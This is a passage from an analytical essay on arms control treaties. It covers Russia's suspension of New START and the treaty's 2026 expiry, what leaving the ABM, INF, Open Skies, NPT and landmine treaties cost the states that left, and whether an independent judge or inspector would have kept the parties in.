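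Russia's complaint about visas and airspace arose after the extension, so the same objection does not apply to it. If true, the complaint might have justified refusing American inspectors, as Russia was already doing, but it could hardly have justified ending data exchanges and notifications, which require no visas.

To argue that circumstances had changed, Russia could cite New START's preamble, in which the two governments speak of a relationship based on "mutual trust, openness, predictability, and cooperation". Little of that remained by 2023. But Russia could hardly say that the change had transformed its obligations when it promised to respect the treaty's limits anyway. Russia had also caused the change, since the relationship collapsed mainly because it had invaded Ukraine. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force is a duty that Russia owes to every member, including the United States.

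Russia also suspended the treaty at once, without the three months' warning that the Vienna Convention normally requires, so the suspension was probably unlawful. Russia could have left lawfully by giving three months' notice under the supreme-interests clause and citing the attacks on its bomber bases. It would then have been free of the treaty by the summer.

### Why suspend instead of leaving?

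Suspending New START had fewer drawbacks for Russia than withdrawing would have. Withdrawal would have released the United States from the limits three years early, and the United States had more room to add warheads to its existing missiles than Russia did. By suspending, Russia kept the limits on American forces, got rid of the inspectors and could offer to resume participation as a concession. Putin could reverse the suspension by decree.

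| Suspension | Main grounds | What continued | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE: Russia, December 2007 | NATO's enlargement; the unratified revision | Meetings of the Joint Consultative Group, until 2015 | Russia withdrew in November 2023 |
| CFE: NATO members, Georgia and Moldova towards Russia, November 2011 | Russia's refusal to perform | Full performance among the other members | NATO members suspended it entirely in 2023 |
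| INF: United States, then Russia, February 2019 | Each accused the other of a breach | Very little | The treaty ended six months later |
| New START: Russia, February 2023 | Support for Ukraine; alleged American breaches | The limits and launch notices | The treaty expired in February 2026 |

The INF suspension was the only one accompanied by a notice of withdrawal, and the INF Treaty was the only suspended treaty that ended quickly. Russia's suspensions of the CFE Treaty and New START lasted 16 years and three years, and the other governments did not get Russia to resume its participation in either. Unlike a notice period, a suspension does not force the other parties to act before a set date. The NATO members took almost four years to respond to Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty.

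Russia appears to have stayed close enough to New START's limits for the treaty to resume, but each year without data made that harder.

### Counting without data

The United States kept reporting on Russia's compliance, but with less evidence. In its New START report of 17 January, the State Department (2025) wrote that without the required data and notifications it could not detail Russia's totals or any reductions. It had lost one of its main ways of learning when Russia destroyed or converted a weapon.

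American intelligence agencies could still monitor Russian forces by satellite. According to FAS, successive State Department reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. But the report covering 2024 found that Russia had probably been close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

The charge is mild, because Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in its last exchange, one below the New START limit, and a single missile returning to service with several warheads could have put it over. American analysts could not prove that Russia had exceeded the limit. They would probably have known if reporting and inspections had continued, since Russia would have had to report the number and an inspector could have checked the warheads on a chosen missile. The finding suggests that Russia largely kept its promise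 to observe the limits, although nobody could confirm this with confidence.

### One more year?

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep respecting New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer would not have brought back inspections or data exchanges. It had to be informal because the two governments had already used the one extension the treaty allowed.

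President Trump initially said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but his administration then gave no formal answer for more than four months (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump wrote on social media that the United States should instead seek a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, explained the policy in Geneva a day later. New START had not covered shorter-range nuclear weapons, and Russia has many more of these than the United States. DiNanno called the result an "intolerable disadvantage". He wanted a new agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and to deal with China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said China would not join such negotiations at this stage and urged the United States to accept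 the Russian offer.

Specialists disagreed about whether Trump should have accepted the offer. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official who had worked on verification policy, called the refusal the right decision in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* Two days before the expiry, Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiating team for New START, warned senators against ignoring the offer and adding warheads, because Russia could add them faster. Johnson had gone further before the expiry, arguing that the United States should keep to the limits alone, even if Russia exceeded them, unless Russia gained a significant military advantage.

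Putin was offering an unverified promise, as critics said, but he asked for no more than he offered, and the United States could have dropped the arrangement at any time. Refusing it brought no inspections either. The better argument for refusal was that a government expecting to need more warheads against both Russia and China had some reason to avoid even an informal limit. DiNanno hinted at this when he said that the United States had nuclear capacity in reserve that the president could use.

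### Abu Dhabi

In the treaty's last days, American and Russian envoys meeting in Abu Dhabi about the war in Ukraine discussed an informal arrangement, and may have come close to one. Liang cites a report by the news site Axios, published the day the treaty expired, that they had talked about observing its limits for another six months while the two governments began new arms control talks. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

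No agreement followed. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to think the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. Asked in mid-February about a "gentlemen's agreement", Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, replied "I know of no such agreement", according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026). Yeaw added that the decision was still up to the president. For the moment, the limits remained as a conditional Russian declaration, which the United States had neither accepted nor rejected.

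### Ten months without talks

The United States and Russia last held a regular dialogue on nuclear weapons under Biden. They met three times before Washington broke it off after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In June 2023 the Biden administration offered to discuss, without preconditions, what should replace New START. Russia refused, saying it could not separate arms control from the war.

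Russia kept that position after the treaty expired, though it sounded more interested in talks. According to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said in June 2026 that he saw signals that Washington might discuss some aspects of nuclear stability. He added that a proper dialogue would require a change in American policy towards Russia. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

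On 28 September Peskov said that arms control talks needed to resume, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavred, he said they should have started long before. A week later, officials of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT met in New York for one of the occasional consultations they have held since 2010. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that none of the five has said what they discussed. During the same week, Yeaw publicly repeated an American accusation that Russia had carried out secret nuclear tests. On 20 October Ryabkov told RIA Novosti that the two countries had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings alongside other events.

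Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Trump had pressed to put nuclear weapons on the agenda. In the fourth and last point of their declaration, the leaders promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). That point sets no date and mentions neither New START nor any limit. Trump and Putin also talked alone for about 40 minutes, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

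The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries, but that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. Kommersant also quotes him as saying it was rash to consider only nuclear weapons when discussing stability, since new kinds of weapon were appearing. According to the Russian agency Bashinform, Putin's foreign policy adviser, Yuri Ushakov, said a few days later that nobody had yet planned three-way consultations on nuclear risks, but that the foreign ministries could arrange the next steps themselves.

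Another round of talks about the war took place in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, and Ryabkov said afterwards that Russia was ready to continue in the same format, according to Sputnik's *Russia is Ready to Continue Talks in Abu Dhabi Meeting Format* (2026). According to the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty, Peskov said around 1 December that American and Russian officials were also exchanging views on a future "security architecture", which Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had begun discussing on a visit to Moscow. These exchanges might one day include nuclear weapons, but neither government has said that they do. On 2 December Peskov complained that relations with Washington had made no progress.

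Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wrote that month that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format. His *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) proposes that the nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia work on a successor to New START. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting smaller, with an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches in advance. The United States and Russia still observe such an agreement from the Cold War. A more ambitious idea is for all three countries to voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach even with every launcher loaded.

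## What did leaving cost?

None of the nuclear treaties included a penalty for leaving. The later consequences were harder negotiations and weapons that the treaties had banned. These often harmed other countries more than the one that had left.

### Paperwork and penalties

Leaving a treaty takes little effort. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005), a study of withdrawals from treaties of every kind, describes the usual notice as a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives a date and no reasons. Arms control treaties are unusual in requiring an explanation, but the main burden was the notice period, which hardly delayed the United States in 2002. Workers broke ground for the first interceptor silos in Alaska on 15 June, two days after the ABM Treaty ended.

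Helfer finds that few treaties outside trade can credibly threaten fines or other sanctions. But negotiators can attach serious consequences to leaving. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy projects, covers their existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. The nuclear treaties contain nothing similar. A state that leaves remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, but another government has to press the claim, and usually no court can hear it.

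A lawful exit can protect a state from retaliation. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans explain in *Insuring the weak* that when a state breaks a treaty, the other members may stop performing their obligations towards it. Lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so it does not give them that reason to retaliate.

### What the leavers gave up

When one side leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends for both. By withdrawing from the ABM and INF treaties, the United States therefore also freed Russia from their limits.

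The United States lost little by leaving the ABM Treaty, because Russia could not afford a nationwide missile defence. By leaving the INF Treaty, it gave up a ban that it said Russia was already breaking, and inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. When it left Open Skies, it lost the right to fly over Russia, but its satellites could observe much of the same territory.

The United States' allies had more to lose than it did. Land-based intermediate-range missiles threaten Europe and Asia far more than the continental United States. Many European governments had no reconnaissance satellites of their own, and they lost their flights over Russia when Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. Commercial and American satellites had already shown Russian troops gathering, so losing the flights probably made little practical difference that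 winter.

Lewis adds that leaving also reduced contact between officials, a loss that is harder to measure. The treaties required officials from both sides to meet regularly, and over the years they learned what worried the other government and formed working relationships. When a treaty ended, the meetings usually did too.

| Exit | Procedure | Formal penalty | What the leaver lost | Reactions | Later negotiations |
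|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2002 | Notes to four governments; six months' wait | None | Limits on Russian missile defences | Russia dropped START II; allies later helped build the defence | Signed a new arms treaty with Russia in May 2002 |
| United States, INF Treaty, 2019 | Six months' wait, with the treaty suspended | None | Ban on Russian intermediate-range missiles | NATO endorsed the American case | Extended New START in 2021 |
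| United States, Open Skies, 2020 | Six months' wait; conference of members | None | Flights over Russia | Ten European governments expressed regret; Russia left a year later | Extended New START in 2021 |
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | One day's notice, by its own count | None for leaving | A member's claim to peaceful nuclear trade | Many governments still reject the exit | Six-country talks began that August |

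America's allies complained about some of these exits but did not punish it for them. Britain and Denmark even let the United States upgrade its radars at Fylingdales and Thule for the missile defence that the ABM Treaty had prohibited. Moscow had complained about both radars in the 1980s.

Russia also kept negotiating legal agreements with the United States despite the ABM withdrawal. In May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Presidents Bush and Putin signed a short treaty on strategic warheads. Lewis quotes Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, as saying that Washington initially "did not think we needed a treaty" and that the Russians wanted one for predictability.

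The exit made missile defence a lasting subject of dispute. Russia insisted that the preamble to New START acknowledge a link between offensive and defensive weapons. When signing, it also declared that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its missiles.

### Weapons after the ABM Treaty

The United States put its first interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004 and had 44 by the end of 2017. That was well under the ABM Treaty's limit of 100, but the treaty allowed interceptors at only one site and banned defenses of the whole country. The new system covered the whole country, so it was legal only because the United States had withdrawn.

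In March 2018 Putin presented several new Russian weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal. They included the Avangard, a manoeuvring glider that carries a warhead at very high speed; the Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile; and a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo. His explanation is only partly convincing, because Soviet engineers had begun work on gliders like the Avangard in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's missile defence plan, and the Sarmat was meant to replace Soviet missiles that were wearing out. American interceptors gave Russia a stronger reason to finish such projects, but it might have built some of them anyway.

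The loss of START II may have mattered more. That agreement would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but Russia abandoned it the day after the ABM Treaty ended. Russia could then keep its old multiple-warhead missiles and later build the RS-24. However, START II might never have entered into force even if the United States had stayed in the ABM Treaty. The Russian parliament had approved START II in 2000 on condition that the ABM Treaty survive, but the US Senate had not approved a related protocol that Moscow required.

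### Weapons after the INF Treaty

The United States tested a land-based Tomahawk cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the INF Treaty ended. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon confirmed that it was launched from an Mk-41, the type of launcher Russia had complained about in Romania, but said the system was not the same as the one there. The test showed that the United States could make a land-based Mk-41 fire Tomahawks, as Moscow had been saying for years, but it did not prove that the Romanian launchers could.

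In April 2024 the US Army brought Typhon, a truck-mounted launcher for Tomahawks and other missiles, to an exercise in the Philippines and left it there afterwards. The INF Treaty would have banned the launcher.

Russia had deployed the 9M729 before the treaty ended. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing it at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If the Ukrainians identified the missile correctly and Russia has not modified it since 2019, its range was already more than twice the 480 kilometres that Russia claimed that year.

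In November 2024 Russia also struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in this strike. The Pentagon said Russia had based the missile on the RS-26. Russia had already promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had not done so, but it dropped that promise in August 2025. The INF Treaty had ended six years earlier, although Lewis calls this decision Russia's withdrawal from it.

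The exit probably changed American forces more than Russian ones. Russia developed and deployed the 9M729 while the treaty was in force, so the American withdrawal cannot have caused it. Whether the withdrawal led to the Oreshnik is less clear. The treaty would have banned it as an intermediate-range missile, but Russia had tested the related RS-26 as a strategic missile and might have deployed that instead. The war in Ukraine gave Russia a reason to use the Oreshnik. The United States had no land-based missile in the banned range in 2019, and it developed one mainly with China in mind.

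### After New START

New START expired without either side withdrawing, so any build-up that follows is not strictly a cost of leaving. A build-up would also be hard to see, because either government could exceed the old limits by putting more warheads on missiles it already has, and satellites cannot count warheads inside a missile's nose. The data exchanges that would have revealed the change stopped in 2023.

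Washington made one preparation in public. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to convert tubes on the navy's ballistic missile submarines so they could carry more missiles. It barred the navy from committing the money before March 2026, a few weeks after the treaty was due to expire. The United States had disabled these tubes to meet the treaty's limit on launchers, so Russia seems to have been right that crews could reverse the change.

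Lewis also reported in 2026 that the United States was actively considering new nuclear tests. New START limited missiles, bombers and warheads but did not ban tests, so its expiry removed no legal barrier to testing.

### What North Korea paid for

North Korea initially benefited from threatening to leave. After it gave notice in 1993, the United States opened direct talks. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and supplies of fuel oil in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme.

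That deal was collapsing before the second exit. In November 2002 the American-led consortium that ran it decided to stop the oil deliveries because Washington had accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium. Two months later North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003 for breaking its safeguards agreement. The Council discussed the case in April but imposed no sanctions.

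The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after it tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, nearly four years after it withdrew from the NPT. Five days after the test, the Council banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in goods for its missile and nuclear programmes, and barred exports of luxury goods to the country. The same resolution demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT, so the Council objected to the exit as well as the test. After further tests, it banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped the country's oil imports.

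The United States also imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, after their 1998 nuclear tests, but lifted most of the sanctions in 2001. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to let India buy reactors and fuel even though it refused to join the treaty. North Korea has faced far heavier penalties, but it differs from India in so many ways that comparing the two cannot show how much its withdrawal from the treaty added to them.

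### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left such a treaty about once every ten days. States left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent. The figures exclude two-party treaties such as the ABM Treaty, partly because the UN's records on them were less reliable.

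Many of these exits cost nothing because the government was ending a defunct agreement or had ratified a newer treaty that automatically replaced the old one. Older treaties were more likely to lose members, and states had left 14 per cent of those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War. The records rarely give a government's reasons for leaving, and they omit threats to leave.

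States seem to leave security treaties less readily than some other kinds. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a study that identified more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, finds that states left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often. It also finds that some of the countries most active in international cooperation, including Canada and Sweden, were among the most likely to leave treaties. Leaving many treaties is therefore weak evidence that a country is hostile to international law.

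Treaty design may affect how often states leave. Daßler and colleagues cite *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) among works arguing that negotiators fit exit terms to the problem a treaty is meant to solve, such as a strong temptation to cheat. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) cites Koremenos and Nau for the theory that longer notice periods may curb free-riding. Nuclear treaties have notice periods of three to six months, though this theory might suggest they need longer ones. Helfer explains that if leaving is easy, governments will do it for their own convenience, but if it is too hard, they may refuse to join or may break the treaty when it becomes a burden.

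### Do other governments cooperate less afterwards?

The best evidence on reputation comes from *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023), which covers 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. States left these treaties 572 times while other members stayed bound. Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave, because one exit can lead to others.

For each exit, Schmidt compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries outside it. Schmidt counted how many treaties each country ratified that the departing state had already joined, and compared how that number changed in the two groups after the exit. If it fell among members but not among outsiders, the exit was the likely cause.

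Schmidt estimates that in the seven years after a state left a treaty, the treaty's members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer such agreements than if they had followed the trend among non-members. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means about 339 ratifications over the seven years instead of 368. The effect was larger when an exit drew more public attention. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

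Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, even though withdrawals are public, which suggests that leaving does not give a state a general reputation for unreliability. Schmidt concludes that governments respond mainly to broken commitments they have experienced themselves. When the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Iran's president said that it had destroyed mutual trust, while Japan and Australia, which were not parties, reacted mildly. In talks to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran demanded a guarantee that the United States would not leave again. The Biden administration could not bind a future president, and the talks failed, though this was only one of several disagreements.

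Schmidt's result applies less directly to nuclear treaties. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and the study excluded two-party treaties because records rarely show which side ended them. A sudden quarrel could also explain both a state's exit and its partners' reduced cooperation afterwards. Schmidt found no fall in cooperation in the two years before the exits, which makes a slow decline in relations a less likely cause, but a quarrel could still have begun in the same year as the exit.

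*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that firms that rate political risk were more likely to downgrade a country after it left an international organisation. Countries that had left were also less likely to win temporary seats on the Security Council, and other governments signed fewer treaties with them.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a later paper by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About nine in ten threats to withdraw were not carried out, and about half of the states that left eventually returned. The paper treats leaving mainly as a bargaining tactic. That fits North Korea's conduct in 1993 better than the American exit from the ABM Treaty, because Washington was not trying to get a better treaty by the time it gave notice.

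The data cover only organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, so they exclude the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. A country can also rejoin an organisation that carried on without it, whereas the United States and Russia would have had to negotiate a new INF Treaty.

### Do voters mind?

Voters have given American presidents little reason to fear losing their own supporters by leaving treaties. Riehl's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports an online survey of 1,026 Americans in July 2020, soon after President Trump announced the withdrawal from Open Skies. The researchers randomly gave some respondents an argument for leaving, some an argument against, some both and some neither. Across the four groups, 74.5 per cent of Democrats opposed the withdrawal and 67.7 per cent of Republicans supported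 it. Riehl gives only these averages, so readers cannot tell whether either argument changed anyone's mind. Riehl also cites a similar partisan split over the INF Treaty.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, ran four experiments with American respondents during Trump's first term. Candidates who promised to leave an imperfect organisation gained support among Republicans and lost it among Democrats. Respondents became more favourable to leaving when the researchers described it as serving the national interest, and this effect came mainly from independents. A supreme-interests clause gives a president similar language to use at home, although the experiments did not test treaties of that kind.

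Leaving an agreement may also lower public support for it. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026), by Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate, describes surveys on the Paris climate agreement. The researchers surveyed some of the American respondents again after Trump left the agreement in January 2025 and found Republican support 9.3 percentage points lower than before. In Argentina, news of the American withdrawal did not meaningfully change support. A president who leaves a treaty may therefore make it harder for a successor to win support for rejoining, at least within the departing president's own party.

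### The landmine ban

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines had been in force for 26 years before any member left. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention. They justified leaving by the need to defend themselves in a worse security situation, according to *Relvastuskontrollilepingutest lahkumine rahvusvahelises õiguses* (Pihlak, 2026), an Estonian thesis on leaving arms control treaties.

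The five followed the convention's withdrawal rules, which require a full explanation of the reasons for leaving but not a threat to supreme interests. Because they left in peacetime, they were not affected by the convention's bar on leaving during a war. That bar did hold back Ukraine, which instead declared a suspension that the convention does not provide for.

The five countries have faced few consequences for leaving so far. The UN secretary-general, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Norway, which also borders Russia but stayed in the convention, criticised the withdrawals. No government imposed sanctions, and none of the five lost its place in NATO or the European Union. Their most obvious expense is military. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the convention and now has to build a new stock.

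Schmidt's finding can't yet be tested on these exits, because the effect he measured was an average over seven years. The effect may well be small, since many of the other members are NATO allies who share the five governments' fear of Russia, and the United States and China never joined. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one country's exit does not usually lead others to leave, and that several exits close together may reflect a shared grievance. Here that grievance would most likely be Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

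Lewis is more critical. She accepts that the Russian threat is real but argues that withdrawing undermines the wider effort to uphold international law, which should hold even when security worsens. Her argument concerns harm that the five governments will mostly not suffer themselves. If they lay mines, civilians may be injured long after a war ends, and other states may find it easier to leave the ban.

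### The states that stayed

These cases cannot show how much an average member would lose by leaving a treaty. Governments leave when they expect to gain more than they lose, so the record consists of governments that had little to lose or much to gain. The United States could leave the ABM Treaty with little loss because its allies depended on it and Russia still wanted agreements with it. The Baltic states could leave the landmine ban with little loss because their allies sympathised. Governments with more to lose would probably have stayed, so the observed losses probably understate what other states would lose by leaving.

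North Korea is a partial exception to this pattern, because it accepted heavy sanctions for its nuclear weapons. But it already traded little with most of the world, and China kept supplying it.

Leaving a treaty could have very different consequences for South Korea. Polls there have for years found a majority in favour of acquiring nuclear weapons, but the government has stayed in the NPT. The country depends on exports, on imported fuel for the reactors that supply about a third of its electricity, and on its alliance with the United States. Leaving could put all of these at risk, but the effects can't be measured because South Korea has never left.

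North Korea is the only state to have given notice of withdrawal from the NPT, which has been in force since 1970 and has nearly 190 other members. This might mean that leaving has severe consequences, but there are other explanations. Most members do not want nuclear weapons and have nothing to gain by leaving. Some that did want them, including Iraq and Libya, stayed in and pursued them in secret. Withdrawing would have alerted other countries, while membership gave these states access to nuclear trade and helped them hide their work.

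A withdrawal clause can also have an effect when nobody uses it. Daßler and colleagues argue that if a state can credibly threaten to leave an organisation, the stronger members may limit their demands so that it stays. The threat need not be public. They therefore warn that rare exits don't show that withdrawal clauses do nothing.

The landmine convention also shows the risk of relying on a treaty's long record of keeping its members. It lost no members for 26 years, then lost five within a few months, when their security situation had changed and they could leave together. The NPT's record is longer and the consequences of leaving it would be more serious, but most of its members have never had a strong reason to leave.

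Iran now has such a reason, and it has already suffered sanctions and air strikes as a member. Leaving could still do it great harm, because it might provoke further attacks and would embarrass Russia, which wants Iran to stay. But the penalties it has already suffered can deter it from leaving only if its government believes that staying would bring relief or that leaving would bring worse.

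## Would an outside judge have kept the parties in?

No court has ever had the power to make binding rulings on a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, so there is no direct evidence of what one would have achieved. Supporters of an outside judge think that it would have settled the facts, and that governments seldom abandon a treaty when everyone can see who is keeping it. Sceptics answer that a verdict changes little unless somebody punishes the losing side. Others think neither Washington nor Moscow would have signed a treaty with a judge in it. On the INF Treaty the doubters are probably right, though a judge could have offered the two governments something that their own talks did not.

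### The case for settling the facts

The argument for a judge is strongest if most governments want to keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume they do. They argue that a government has usually spent years shaping a treaty to suit its interests, that its officials follow the rules out of routine because reconsidering each decision takes effort, and that officials feel bound by law. They admit that nobody can prove this with statistics, since it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend the assumption as more useful than the rival one, that states break treaties whenever doing so serves their interests.

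On this view, few breaches are deliberate. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to do what it promised, or the change it promised may take years. A treaty can also survive some misconduct, much as American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. Chayes and Chayes think nearly all the arms control violations that Washington accused Moscow of each year were open to honest argument. The exception was the Krasnoyarsk radar, and even then the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty.

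If honest disagreement causes most disputes, a judge could do a lot of good. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the ABM Treaty. A new legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against detailed rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests cleared the same way. An independent judge could have examined the rules in private and told both governments whether the rules were sound.

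The later disputes over flights above Kaliningrad and over American submarine tubes would have suited a judge even better. In each, the two governments disagreed only about what the treaty allowed, and courts regularly decide such questions.

Chayes and Chayes think governments can clarify a treaty's meaning by arguing about it in front of others. They suspect that judicial settlement would have drawbacks, and they do not call for a court.

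### What a second opinion is worth

A calculation shows how much an independent inspector could help when the facts are in doubt. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a government is cheating. The other side's intelligence agencies catch 90 per cent of cheats but wrongly accuse 10 per cent of governments that are complying.

In 10,000 such cases, 1,000 governments cheat and 9,000 comply. The agencies accuse 900 of the cheats and 900 of the compliant governments, so only half of the accusations are correct, even though the agencies judge nine governments in ten correctly. This happens because most governments comply, so even a small error rate among them produces many false accusations.

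If an inspector then examines the 1,800 accused governments, catching 95 per cent of cheats and wrongly condemning 2 per cent of innocent governments, and its mistakes are independent of the agencies' mistakes, it will condemn 855 cheats and 18 innocent governments. A confirming report therefore raises the chance that an accused government is cheating from 50 per cent to about 98 per cent. The inspector will clear 882 innocent governments and 45 cheats, so a clearing report cuts the chance to about 5 per cent.

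This works only if the inspector checks the accusation independently. If the inspector relied on the accuser's files, and was misled along with the accuser in half of the cases where the accusation was false, a confirming report would raise the chance of guilt to only about 66 per cent. A judge whose only evidence about the 9M729 was American intelligence would have been in much the same position.

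The calculation also assumes that the report's reader is undecided. An ally without its own satellites may well be, but the accuser and the accused have usually made up their minds.

| Reader of the report | Belief in guilt beforehand | After a confirming report | After a clearing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided ally | 50% | 98% | 5% |
| Accuser with strong evidence | 99% | Over 99.9% | 83% |
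| Accused government that knows it cheated | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An accuser who was already 99 per cent sure of the other side's guilt would still think it very likely after the inspector had cleared that side, and would probably conclude that the inspector had missed something. A guilty government already knows that it cheated, so it would learn from a report only whether it had been caught. Since this inspector catches 95 per cent of cheats, the government's best course is to keep the inspector out.

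Refusing an inspection is some evidence of guilt, but innocent governments have military secrets to protect too. If 80 per cent of guilty governments refused an inspection and 40 per cent of innocent ones did, a refusal would raise an undecided ally's estimate of the chance of guilt from 50 per cent to only 67 per cent.

### A verdict without a penalty

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply but think this proves little, because governments choose which treaties to sign and mostly choose ones that are easy to follow. They imagine a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. Her district's orchestras have switched to easier pieces, so they play as few wrong notes as those in a better-funded district. She doesn't notice the switch and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.

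Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently than they would have without it. By that measure, many arms treaties were shallow. SALT II would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as both already planned. A deep treaty gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a heavier penalty. In their illustrative trade model, two countries can sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper agreements need heavier penalties regardless.

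The main naval powers agreed at Washington in the 1920s to limit their warships, and what followed is a good example of deliberate cheating. Japan broke the limits systematically and often secretly, and the United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, but that does not explain why ships were so much heavier than their governments announced. A judge might have exposed the cheating, but the American government did little even about the violations it already knew of.

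The INF Treaty fits this argument less well, because it was deep but had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect the treaty was less deep than it looks, because Soviet policy was changing so fast that Moscow might have cut its forces anyway. Later events support their wider point. By the mid-2000s Russia wanted missiles of the banned kind, so the same ban required a much larger sacrifice than it had in 1987, and the penalty for cheating had not grown.

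Trade law provides an example of outside judges whose rulings can be backed by penalties. Under the old world trade agreement, either party to a dispute could block the ruling of an expert panel, and members authorised retaliation only once. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced that system in 1995, rulings took effect unless every member objected, and a winner could raise its own tariffs against a loser that did not comply. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have agreed to the deeper trade commitments of the 1990s without this change.

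Arms treaties have no penalty as convenient as a tariff, which a country that wins a trade case can raise for a few months and then lower. The main penalty in an arms dispute is the costly rearmament that Iklé described. Even in trade, the penalty did not protect the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases by December 2019 because the United States had blocked so many appointments to it.

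### Would they have signed?

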